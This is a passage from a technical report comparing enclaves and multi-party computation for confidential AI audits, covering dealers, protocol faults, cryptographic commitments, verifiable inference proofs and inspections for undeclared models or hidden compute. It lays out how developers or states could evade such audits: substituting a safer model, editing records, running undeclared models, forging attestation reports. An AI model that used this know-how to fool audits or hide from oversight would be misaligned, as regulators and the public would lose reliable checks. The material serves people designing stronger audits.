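An enclave's host can also stop the computation, but if it switches off the machine before the enclave releases anything, it learns nothing, whereas an MPC party that stops may already know the score. The host also controls the network connection, so if the enclave sends the score to both sides at once, the host can keep its own copy and block the evaluator's. The program could wait for a signed receipt from the evaluator before releasing the developer's copy, but then the evaluator could read the score and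 withhold the receipt. Sending the result to the evaluator first carries the same risk, but an evaluator has less reason than the developer to suppress a bad score.

If both sides must get the result, they need a neutral host for the enclave, or a third computing party and a protocol that guarantees delivery when two of the three are honest. The two sides should also agree in advance on what happens if a run stops without explanation. Requiring the final report to mention every stopped run would make it harder for a developer to keep trying until it gets a score it likes.

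### The dealer

Sigma and FuseFSS get part of their speed from a dealer that prepares the random material. The dealer never receives the private inputs, but it knows the numbers that hide them. For applicant 1, it chose a = 5. If either server sends it d = −4, the dealer can add the two numbers and learn that the decision was 1. An evaluator and a developer who use a dealer therefore still have to trust a third organisation, even though each runs its own server.

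A dishonest dealer could also corrupt the result. If it hands out shares of c = 36 instead of 35, the product becomes 2. The servers can detect bad triples by checking one against another, which they then discard, but no test can show whether the dealer kept a copy of the triples.

The dealer can finish its work and delete everything before the inputs arrive, which reduces the risk if it really does so. It belongs in the table of parties, with its own administrator and cloud company. Only small audits such as Case B can easily do without a dealer.

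Hardware could also help. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues describe a protocol between two cloud providers that uses trusted hardware only to bootstrap the computation. An enclave that acted as the dealer would hold random numbers instead of weights or questions. Someone who broke into it would still need the masked values from one of the servers, so neither owner should host it.

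### Faults in MPC software

A security proof covers the protocol as written, but programmers can depart from it without noticing. Ma and colleagues warn that building a separate protocol by hand for each function makes it easy to introduce subtle errors when numbers wrap round or change sign. Reusing random masks is another risk, for the same reason as reusing a Beaver triple. A server could reuse masks by accident after an administrator restores it from a backup.

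Software designed to be secure against malicious parties has also failed. SIMC, a 2022 system for running private models, could leak the model's intermediate values when programmers combined its check values with certain garbled-circuit optimizations.

The best-known MPC faults come from cryptocurrency wallets, which use MPC to split a signing key between machines. In 2023, the wallet company Fireblocks disclosed that some products kept signing after a failed signature, which the original protocol forbids. Whether each attempt succeeded or failed revealed one bit of the key, so an attacker could recover the whole key after 256 attempts. An audit program that automatically retries after an abort could have the same kind of flaw.

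Running public questions through the software won't find these leaks, because a leaking protocol can still give the right score. The owners need a specialist to read the code and test how it responds to malformed messages. There should be less code to review than in an enclave, where the trusted computing base includes a whole virtual machine.

### What the mathematics assumes

Some parts of MPC have information-theoretic security, meaning they keep data secret however much computing power an attacker has. A server holding the share 37 can't learn whether the decision was 0 or 1, because a matching second share exists for either answer and both shares are equally likely. Beaver triples from an honest dealer preserve this security.

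Other parts depend on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. Two parties can't compute most functions with information-theoretic security without outside help, such as a dealer, so owners who want to trust nobody else have to rely on a hardness assumption. Three servers with an honest majority can avoid these assumptions in the protocol itself, but they normally need them for the encrypted connections that carry the shares.

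This distinction became urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure online traffic are weaker than believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has set for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms.

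The best clues come from an advisory that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December. In it, the agency tells organisations to look for several elliptic-curve systems but doesn't list RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and considers RSA and the larger curve P-384 possible stopgaps. But in *Prince*, Constantin (2026) reports a warning from the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare that RSA may be affected too.

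Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, also concludes that P-256 is probably weak but finds no way to tell how much an attack would cost. The table assumes that Valsorda is right about the curves.

| Part of the audit | What it relies on | What the owners should do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shares and MACs | No hardness assumption | Nothing |
| Encrypted connections | Often a 256-bit curve | Use post-quantum key exchange |
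| Name matching in Case B | Often a 256-bit curve | Move to a stronger method before using real names |
| Garbled circuits and function secret sharing | A cipher such as AES; the set-up often uses elliptic curves | Replace the curves in the set-up |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lattice problems, or factoring in some additive versions | Ask which version the software uses |
| Attestation on Intel TDX | P-256 signatures | Ask the manufacturer for a replacement |

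The security of the connections matters even if nobody can break their encryption today, because someone could record an upload now and decrypt it later. If an owner sends both shares to outside servers, decrypting both recordings would reveal its data, even though the shares have no mathematical weakness. An owner that runs one of the servers sends out only one share, and a recording of that share is useless by itself.

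Name matching is more exposed. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly explained how the weakness affects related tools, including some that private matching systems use. If the agency worked out the lender's secret exponent, it could encrypt every name in its own file and find out which of those people had applied for a loan.

AES looks safe for now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, but only on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

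Homomorphic encryption needs more care, because many versions rely on problems about structured lattices, which also underlie several NIST standards. According to the December statement, its findings are unrelated to lattices, but Anthropic had separately found a quantum attack on some lattice problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judges that the attack requires far too much computation to threaten the current standards. However, the speed-up grows with the size of each structured component, which the standards keep at 256. Homomorphic encryption usually needs components in the thousands, so CIRG's estimate doesn't automatically apply to it. The attack would still need a large quantum computer, but the ethnicity records in Case B could remain sensitive until one is built.

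Enclave attestation also depends on elliptic-curve signatures. Intel's documentation shows that a TDX attestation report carries a P-256 signature. AMD's reports use P-384, and the attestation service that Schambach and colleagues use supports Ed25519, which is based on Curve25519. If an attacker could calculate a private P-256 key from the public one, they could sign a false TDX report without an Intel chip. Revoking the key wouldn't help, because a new P-256 key would have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography as it moves customers to TDX, but owners should ask whether this covers attestation on the machine they plan to use.

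Garrett suggests comparing the cost of breaking a key mathematically with the cost of extracting it from the hardware. The equipment for TEE.fail, a hardware attack, cost under $1,000, so a developer that hosts its own enclave may gain little from a mathematical attack. A mathematical attack would make a larger difference to people with no physical access to an Intel server, because they could forge its attestation reports too.

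## Checking that the audited model and data are the real ones

Even if the chip is sound or the computing parties are honest, both methods run the audit on whatever inputs the owners supply, so a developer can pass Case A by submitting a safer model than the one it sells. In Case B, the lender can edit its decisions, and in Case C the developer can delete the worst log entries before the check begins. The evaluator can also supply a bad input, such as an answer key that marks safe answers as unsafe. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) note in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that parties may alter their audit inputs by accident as well as maliciously.

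*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team tests, in which people try to provoke bad behavior, can't show that the served model is the expected version. Two versions could give the same answers to every question the testers try but different answers to other questions.

### How 35 records change a finding

The lender with 1,000 applicants in each group approved 620 in one and 550 in the other, a gap of 7 percentage points. Suppose a regulator investigates any gap above 5 points. If the lender changes 21 refusals in the second group to approvals, that group's count rises to 571 and the gap falls to 4.9 points.

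The lender can choose which records to change by guessing applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and postcodes. Suppose its guesses are right 80% of the time. It picks 35 refused applicants it thinks belong to the second group, 28 of whom do, and marks them all as approved. The approval counts become 627 and 578, and the gap is again 4.9 points. The lender has edited less than 2% of its file, and either method will correctly compute the gap from the false records and report it.

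The applicants could expose this, because each has a letter with the real decision. If 100 randomly chosen applicants compared their letters with the file, the chance that at least one would find a false record would be about 84%. The auditor would have to find these people without relying on the lender's list, and volunteers aren't a random sample. The applicants would also need a way to check their own records without seeing anyone else's.

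### How a commitment works

A commitment is a short published value that binds a party to a particular model or dataset without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash:

1. The owner adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file and computes the hash of both together.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere it can't alter later, such as a dated public log.
3. At the audit, it supplies the file and the salt as private inputs.
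4. The audit program recomputes the hash and stops if the result differs from the published one.

With a good hash function, nobody can find a second file that gives the same hash. The salt prevents anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash, as they could with plain hashed names in Case B.

For a file with many records, the owner can use a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each salted record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value remains, and publishes that value. To show that a record is in the file, the owner reveals the salted record and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. With 2,000 applicants, that takes 11 hashes. Each applicant can check one decision without learning anything about the others.

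The same technique helps detect a faulty test set. The evaluator in Case A commits to its questions and answer key before the run. Afterward, a reviewer independent of both sides picks 200 of the 5,000 questions at random, and the evaluator reveals those questions and their answers. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, the reviewer should find about ten errors.

A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since the owner published the hash. If the lender edits its records on Monday and commits on Tuesday, the hash will match the edited file. The lender should commit to each day's decisions that same day, before it knows what an auditor will ask, and print the commitment on the applicants' letters.

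*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. An enclave signs a record containing a hash of the original application, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the result. Applicants who kept their files can hash them and check that the agency started from the right document. Bicakci notes that this doesn't show the score was fair.

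### Checking the commitment during the audit

In an enclave, this check is quick because the program can read the model directly. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights is 14 GB, so hashing it at 1 GB per second takes 14 seconds.

With MPC, the servers have only shares of the weights. Hash functions use many AND operations, and the servers have to exchange messages for each one. SHA3-256, a standard hash function, needs 38,400 ANDs for each 136-byte block. Hashing 14 GB of weights therefore takes about 4 trillion ANDs. At two bits per AND, each server would send about 1 TB, not counting preprocessing.

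Waiting for messages is a bigger problem. Each block takes 24 rounds of messages and depends on the block before it, so 103 million blocks need about 2.5 billion rounds. At half a millisecond per round, that takes about two weeks. A Merkle tree lets the servers hash many pieces at the same time, which removes most of the waiting but doesn't reduce the traffic.

Lycklama and colleagues avoid computing a hash on shares. Suppose a model has only three weights, 3, 5 and 2, and arithmetic wraps round at 101. The developer uses the weights to define a polynomial:

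g(β) = 3β + 5β² + 2β³

The developer then publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that later lets it prove the value of g at any chosen point. At the audit, the developer enters its weights as shares, and the servers jointly choose a random β, such as 4. They calculate 12 + 80 + 128 = 220, which wraps to 18. This takes little computation because each server only multiplies its own shares by public numbers and adds the results. The developer then proves that the committed polynomial also gives 18 at β.

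If the developer had entered 3, 5 and 1 instead, the servers would have got 55, and the developer couldn't have produced a valid proof. Two different polynomials of this kind with n weights agree at no more than n points. The real system chooses β from a range of numbers with more than 70 digits, so a false model has almost no chance of passing. Revealing the 18 would leak a little about the weights, so the protocol first adds a random number that the developer has also committed to.

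### Receipts that link an audit to earlier decisions

Lycklama and colleagues built this check into Arc, a system designed for audits that happen long after a model has made a decision. For example, several banks might train a credit model on their combined records, and a customer who was refused a loan might ask why a year later. By then, the banks could supply data that differs from what the model was trained on, or the model's owner could supply a different model.

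Arc prevents this by issuing receipts. When training ends, the model's owner gets a receipt with commitments to each bank's data, the random numbers used in training and the finished model. The banks and the servers that did the training sign it. When the model makes a decision, the customer receives a longer receipt that adds commitments to the application and the answer.

At the audit, the customer submits the receipt and the application, the banks submit their data and the owner submits the model. The servers check the signatures, compare every input with its commitment and only then run the audit. If an input doesn't match, the protocol identifies who supplied it. Training and decisions can run without MPC, but the receipt then needs a cryptographic proof that they were run correctly.

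Arc supports several kinds of audit:

- **Robustness:** whether small changes to the application would change the decision.
- **Fairness:** whether the model treats similar people in the same way.
- **Accountability:** which training records, or which bank's data, had the most influence on the decision.
- **Explanation:** which details of the application mattered most.

Earlier systems either recomputed a hash on secret shares or used Pedersen commitments, which commit to each number separately. The table shows how much time each approach added to private training with three semi-honest servers on a local network. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the larger figures.

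| Model | Training alone | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 weights | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Small image model, 431,000 weights | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Larger image model, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

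The customer's receipt is also small, at 720 bytes in Arc compared with 11 GB for BERT with Pedersen commitments. For a single decision, Arc's checks take a few seconds to a few minutes, which is at least ten times as long as the decision itself. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, checking a 7-billion-weight model would take several hours. In Case A, that check is needed only once for all 5,000 questions, so it would be a modest addition to a 17.6-hour run.

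Arc guarantees only consistency, so if the banks, the training servers and the model's owner all conspire, they can invent a dataset, train a model on it and issue valid receipts. The prototype signs receipts with a 256-bit elliptic curve and builds its commitments on another curve. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 extend to these curves, a cheating owner might be able to forge a receipt or match an old commitment to a different model.

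### From the audited model to the one being served

Even if the evaluator in Case A tests the model in the commitment, customers still need to know that the same model answers their questions. *Attestable Audits* proposes a three-step protocol for this that runs each step in an enclave.

The optional preparation step is for a model too large for the audit machine. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, then signs a statement linking the full model's hash to the compressed model's hash.

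During the audit, the enclave runs the test on both sides' encrypted uploads, then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. The signed statement goes into a public log.

The developer serves the model from another enclave, which fetches the audit statement from the log and does not start if the loaded model has a different hash. With each reply, the user gets a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the question and the answer. The user's software checks this statement against the log. A user who gets a harmful reply can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

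The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with weights compressed to 4 bits, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It processed 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

| | Compressed model in an enclave | 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Similarity score on a summary test | 0.47 | 0.58 |
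| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, 5,000 answers of 200 tokens would take 6.3 days and cost $58. A confidential H100 would avoid almost all of the delay, which comes from the lack of a GPU.

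A more basic weakness of the preparation step is that it lets the developer serve the full model after an audit of only the compressed one. The protocol treats the compressed model as a valid approximation, but the two models in the table differ by 7.5 points on the knowledge test. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but a customer would also want to know whether the two behave alike. Now that enclaves can use large GPUs, an evaluator should insist on testing the version that customers get. The statement should also cover the system prompt and safety filters, because a developer can alter a model's behavior without changing its weights.

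Customers can't yet do this with some of the main cloud services. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers enclave-protected model replies through its API, although both companies sell enclaves.

### Convincing people who took no part

A newspaper reader or a foreign regulator may want to check an audit's result without trusting the people who ran it. A signed attestation report lets them do this if they trust the chip maker and the software. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip.

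To make a zero-knowledge proof, the model's owner first commits to the weights, then runs the model and writes every calculation as an equation between whole numbers. A reader can't check billions of equations, so the proof system combines them into a few random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The random numbers come from a hash of the owner's earlier messages, so the owner can't pick numbers that would let a false calculation pass, and anyone can repeat the tests later. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

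South's *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025) describes using such proofs to support claims about a model's performance and fairness. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the method computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, but that assessment was soon outdated. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a particular reply.

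*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The work per GPU is about 72 times that of running the model normally.

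If each question in Case A filled one such request, generating 5,000 proofs would take about 13 hours on one H100 and cost about $65 at $5 an hour. The proofs would take up 94 GB, and a reader with 24 processor threads could check them in about 73 minutes by running one check at a time on each thread.

These proofs have limits that matter for an audit. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, the model's most likely next one, which suits one-word answers. An optional setting covers a whole reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve's proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, because floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the batch. Solberg reports that this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Unless the developer serves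 the whole-number version to its customers, the proof covers a model that is similar, but not identical, to the one they use.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies and proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are public.

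Neither system solves the privacy problem in Case A by itself. Whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions, and a reader who checks a FlashProve proof needs to see the question. An evaluator could publish proofs for questions it no longer needs to keep secret.

Publicly verifiable MPC allows the inputs to stay separate. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) defines it as MPC in which the computing parties jointly produce a result and a proof, and anyone can check both against the published commitments to the inputs. *Enigma* (2015) had already described a version that would expose a false result even if every computing party cheated. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) applies the idea to noisy counts like those in Case B. Each person splits their answer among several servers and publishes commitments to the shares, and if a server cheats, the public verifier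 can identify it.

| | Signed attestation report | Zero-knowledge proof | Publicly verifiable MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader relies on for a correct result | The chip, its signing keys and the measured software | The mathematics and the checking software | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Who can see the private inputs | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Whoever makes the proof | Nobody, if the computing parties don't pool their shares |
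| Extra work | Usually under 25% on one H100 | About 72 times for FlashProve | MPC's overhead plus the proof |

The checking software can have faults too. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Undeclared models and logs

These techniques can check a model or file that somebody has declared, but they can't show that no other exists. A developer could commit to one model, pass the audit, prove that every public reply came from that model, and still run a more dangerous one for its own staff. In Case C, the developer could commit to its logs every hour while one group of agents writes to an undeclared log. Arc has the same gap, because Lycklama and colleagues assume that people learn which models exist through some separate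 channel.

Access to production systems, which serve real users, partly closes this gap. An auditor can send requests through ordinary customer accounts and check the signed statement or proof for each reply. If 1% of requests secretly go to another model that can't produce a valid statement or proof, a random sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that went to that model. This works only if the developer can't recognize the auditor's accounts. An auditor with access to the system that distributes requests can also see every model that receives them and compare the number of requests logged with the number billed. If customers paid for 10 million requests and the log contains 9 million, the developer has to explain the difference.

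Models that only staff use don't appear in customer traffic, so someone has to inspect the machines. Inspectors can compare the equipment with purchase records and electricity use, then choose machines at random and measure what each is running. If 20 of 1,000 machines run an undeclared model, checking 100 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. The developer mustn't know which machines the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors have to check them quickly, before anyone can shut down or move a program. Interviews with staff may reveal systems that the inspectors wouldn't think to look for.

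Inspectors on a visit can check only the buildings they know about. Chip sales records, cloud bills and power contracts can point to others, but inspectors need the authority to demand those documents and to enter the buildings at short notice. A visit with every question agreed in advance, like the six-day investigation at OpenAI, can't establish what else a company is running.

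## Choosing a method, or combining the two

The choice between an enclave and MPC depends on the size of the computation, who might attack it and how much harm a leak would do. Commitments, proofs and inspections work with both methods, so they don't determine the choice.

### Seven questions in order

The early questions can rule out a method before anyone has to negotiate over hosts and chips.

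1. How large is the function? Sums, counts and exact matching take little time under MPC, so both methods remain possible. A language model with 7 billion weights needs hours for one-word answers and weeks for paragraphs. If the estimate runs past the date when somebody needs the result, shrink the test or drop MPC.
2. Must the architecture or the code stay secret? If so, use an enclave, because MPC servers normally need the full list of operations. If the secrets are only weights, questions or records, both methods remain possible.
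3. Who would host the machine? An enclave works best on a host that gains nothing from the secret. If the other party is the only possible host, an owner who suspects deliberate cheating should rule the enclave out.
4. Do the parties accept a common chip maker? If one owner refuses to trust the chip's maker, the parties need MPC or a combination.
5. Are there independent computing parties? Two owners can each run a server and need nobody else, provided the protocol has malicious security and no outside dealer. If they want outside servers but the candidates share an administrator or a government, MPC is little safer than a single trusted intermediary.
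6. How long must the secret hold? An enclave destroys its memory key at shutdown, so an attack invented next year can't reach this year's data unless somebody recorded the encrypted upload and can break its encryption. Outside MPC servers can keep their shares and pool them ten years later. An owner whose secret lasts a lifetime should therefore run one of the servers itself.
7. What would a breach cost? Let L be the loss from a breach, C the extra cost of MPC, and p(enclave) and p(MPC) the chances of a breach with each method. MPC is worth the money if

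C < (p(enclave) − p(MPC)) × L

With malicious security, MPC adds roughly $20,000 in data charges to Case A, excluding preprocessing. If the evaluator could replace leaked questions for $20,000, MPC would break even only if it prevented a leak that was otherwise certain. If leaked weights would cost the developer $50 million, MPC would break even by lowering the chance of a breach by 0.04 percentage points. Nobody knows these chances precisely, but the two thresholds are so far apart that a rough guess is enough to choose a method.

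If both methods are still options after the first five questions, MPC is the better default for a small computation, because it adds little overhead and doesn't depend on a chip's security. An enclave is the better default for anything that runs a large model. If neither method is still an option, the owners can shrink the test until MPC can run it, look for a neutral host, or combine the methods.

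### The argument for enclaves

Raluca Ada Popa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the two methods in the Communications of the ACM article. She finds both fast enough for sums and counts, and would choose between them based on security and ease of deployment. She considers only enclaves practical for complex database queries or training a large model. One of her examples is Jana, an MPC database that the US defense research agency DARPA funded for over four years. Its developers reported that some queries ran up to 10,000 times slower than they would without protection.

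MPC also means more work for the organisations. Besides paying specialists to redesign the program, each has to run a server on its own premises or in its private cloud, which Popa says can be a deal-breaker.

Her most telling example is the messaging app Signal, which needed to find out which of a user's contacts also use Signal without learning the whole contact list. This is private set intersection, a task well suited to cryptography. Signal considered cryptographic methods, judged them too slow and expensive at its scale, and chose enclaves with oblivious memory access. The example is less decisive for Case B, which matches two files once a quarter and can wait half an hour for the answer.

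Popa also argues that an attacker has to defeat two defenses, the cloud company's ordinary security and then the enclave. When she wrote, before the physical attacks of 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had defeated both on a major public cloud. Like the argument about collusion, this argument fails when the owner fears the cloud company itself, which has already passed the first defense. Popa also helped develop Opaque, a commercial product that runs on enclaves.

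Duddu and He instead argue that enclaves can help when a comparison depends on meaning. Suppose two banks each hold a secret list of suspicious behavior. One list includes a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000, and the other includes an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. Private set intersection finds no match because the entries describe the same trick in different words, but a language model in an enclave could recognize that they match.

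OpenMined offers MPC to anyone who distrusts enclaves, but it used enclaves for both of its tests with AI developers. Trask and colleagues use "secure multi-party computation" to describe two people computing inside one enclave, so an owner who asks a supplier for MPC should check whether the supplier means a protocol between separate servers.

### The argument for MPC

Inside an enclave, the processor works on both owners' data unencrypted, so one serious flaw can expose both the weights and the questions. If the owners instead run an MPC protocol between their own servers, a thief who breaks into the developer's server gets the weights already stored there, but only a share of each question, which is useless on its own. Popa acknowledges both this advantage and MPC's smaller trusted computing base.

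Enclave flaws also keep appearing. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find more side channels and argue that data should stay safe even when an enclave fails. Both work at Google, which sells enclaves and used one for the Gemini tests, so they are not criticizing a competitor's technology.

The case for MPC is strongest when the computation is small and the data must stay secret for a long time. It weakens as the model grows, because an audit that would take two months may never happen. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) still describes MPC as several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, even with specialized hardware.

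Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a platform that lets a model's owner and a benchmark's owner choose among five arrangements: trusting the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or a third party, or using an enclave or MPC. They call the enclave's overhead "negligible" and MPC's "tractable", though the second description is fair for one-word answers from the model but not for long ones. They don't recommend one arrangement for every case, but they suggest MPC for owners who require cryptographic security.

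Data protection authorities focus on the people whose data is held. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), has separate chapters on enclaves, MPC and private set intersection. A law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *ICO issues new guidance on privacy enhancing technologies*, reports that the guidance distinguishes input privacy from output privacy and lets organisations combine techniques to get both. Enclaves and MPC both protect inputs, so the lender in Case B also needs noise or a minimum group size to protect outputs, whether it picks an enclave or MPC.

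### Verdicts for four audits

The fourth audit, Case D, involves two rival states that have agreed to limit AI training. Each has to check the other's data centers without revealing its own military or commercial secrets.

| | Case A: safety test | Case B: lending bias | Case C: log check | Case D: rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 5,000 runs of a language model | Matching and counting | Comparing passwords; perhaps reading conversations | Comparing records; rerunning samples of AI work |
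| Secret code or architecture | Usually | No | Perhaps the auditor's detector | Yes |
| Likely host | Developer or a neutral organisation | Each owner runs a server | Developer or a neutral organisation | Inspected state or a neutral site |
| Common chip maker | Yes | Yes, if needed | Yes | Probably not |
| Independent computing parties | The two owners | The two owners | None, unless the auditor has secrets | The two states |
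| Secret lasts | Until someone replaces the questions or the model | A lifetime | Years | Decades |
| Cost of a breach | $20,000 for questions, tens of millions for weights | Lasting harm to up to a million people | Exposed customers and trade secrets | A military or strategic loss |

**Case A.** An enclave is by far the better choice, and it should run on a machine that a neutral organisation guards. For long answers from a 7-billion-weight model, an enclave takes 13 minutes and MPC takes 52 days. For one-word answers, an enclave takes 5 minutes and MPC takes 17.6 hours. But the largest models have over a trillion weights, and if MPC's running time grew in proportion, even one-word answers from such a model would take more than three months.

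One remaining weakness is that both owners' assets share a virtual machine, with only software separating them. *2cVM* addresses this with an enclave design that confines data to declared channels and lets each party verify the computation's structure before contributing data.

MPC becomes the better choice if the architecture is public, one-word answers are enough and the owners can't agree on a host. They could then run 500 questions under MPC instead of 5,000. At TRUCE's speed, this would take 1.7 hours. If malicious security doubles both the time and the data charges, it would take about 3.5 hours and cost about $2,000 in data charges. These figures again exclude preprocessing.

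**In Case B, MPC is moderately better than an enclave.** The lender and the agency should each run a server, using a protocol with malicious security and no outside dealer. An enclave would be faster, but saving half an hour every quarter isn't worth the added risk to ethnicity records that stay sensitive for a lifetime. Messy data is the most likely reason to choose an enclave instead, since it could measure the gap more accurately if exact matching would miss many misspelled names. The agency might also have to accept an enclave if it has nobody to run a server.

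**In Case C, an enclave is clearly the better choice if the auditor's warning signs are public.** MPC's main benefit, hiding several owners' inputs from one another, is then irrelevant. The auditor can trust a "no" from an attested enclave if the developer can't tamper with the machine, which again favors a neutral host or chips that both sides have identified in advance.

Cryptography would be a better choice than the enclave in two cases. If the check only compares passwords with a list, a zero-knowledge proof about a committed log could give the same answer without requiring trust in a chip. If the auditor has secret warning signs that appear word for word in the logs, the two sides could use private set intersection. The enclave remains the better choice if the auditor needs a model to read conversations.

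**Case D: MPC is much better for comparing records.** Suppose State 1 has a secret list, drawn from export records and intelligence, of chips it believes State 2 has bought. State 2 has a confidential inventory of the chips in its declared data centers. Private set intersection can count the listed chips that are missing from the inventory without showing either state the other's file. Each state runs its own server with software it has checked, so neither has to trust a foreign chip maker to protect its file from the other.

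This also makes lying risky, because State 2 doesn't know which chips are on the list. If the list covers 60% of State 2's chips and State 2 leaves out ten at random, the chance that none of them is on the list is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

A declared chip can still do forbidden work, so comparing records isn't enough. Gloria Z points out that an attestation report covers only one virtual machine, and the same host could start a second, unmonitored one. A data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, needs to hide only 1% of its capacity to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days.

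Inspectors would therefore have to choose logged jobs at random and rerun them. MPC is far too slow for that, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable. The best available choice is a guarded room at a neutral site, with machines that both states have inspected and no outside connection. Enclaves can add protection there, but most of it has to come from the guards and the walls.

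Running each job on one American and one Chinese machine would help with correctness, since a false result would go unnoticed only if both machines produced it. It would not help with secrecy, because each machine would have access to all the data, and a backdoor in either one would be enough to leak it. Small numerical differences between the chips would also make the results harder to compare.

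The conclusion about reruns would reverse if both states could inspect an open chip design, check its manufacturing, and agree on who creates the keys. Each state could then keep trusted monitors inside the other's data centers instead of moving samples to a neutral site. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny variations in its material, as a possible solution to the problem of who creates the keys.

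### Shares in enclaves from different makers

Each MPC server can run inside its own enclave, with the enclaves on chips from different makers. An operator who wants to pool shares must first break its own enclave, and a flaw in one maker's chip exposes too few shares to reveal anything. This removes the need to trust any single chip maker and much of the need to trust the operators. Popa helped Signal build such a system to recover users' secret keys, with different enclaves on three clouds.

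Running MPC inside enclaves takes MPC's full running time plus the enclaves' overhead. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran MPC across servers with three enclave technologies: Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and CSV from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker. In tests on TDX, the overhead was below 10% for most tasks and at most 18%, compared with the same malicious-secure MPC outside an enclave. The servers were close together on a fast network, and none of the tasks involved a large language model.

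TeeDAO can also protect secrets that must be stored for a long time. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, the other servers can vote to remove the affected ones and refresh the shares. For example, if the loan decision 1 is split into 37 and 65 modulo 101, the servers can jointly create random shares of zero, such as 10 and 91, and add them to the old shares to get 47 and 55. The new shares still represent 1, but a thief who stole 37 last month and steals 55 today gets a sum of 92, which doesn't reveal the decision. For 1,000 stored secrets on four TDX servers, refreshing the shares for a new group took about 2.4 seconds. Refreshing works only if the attacker hasn't already collected enough shares from the same period to reconstruct the secret.

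The chips should be chosen as carefully as the organisations. With four servers, TeeDAO tolerates one broken enclave, and any two shares reveal the secret. The mixed group of four that Xu and colleagues tested had two TDX machines, so an attack that worked on both would reveal it. Intel made three of the four chips, which would also rule the group out for Case D. No maker should supply more chips than the number of broken enclaves the protocol tolerates. The owners should also check for shared designs, since Hygon's processors descend from a design that AMD licensed.

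### An enclave as the dealer

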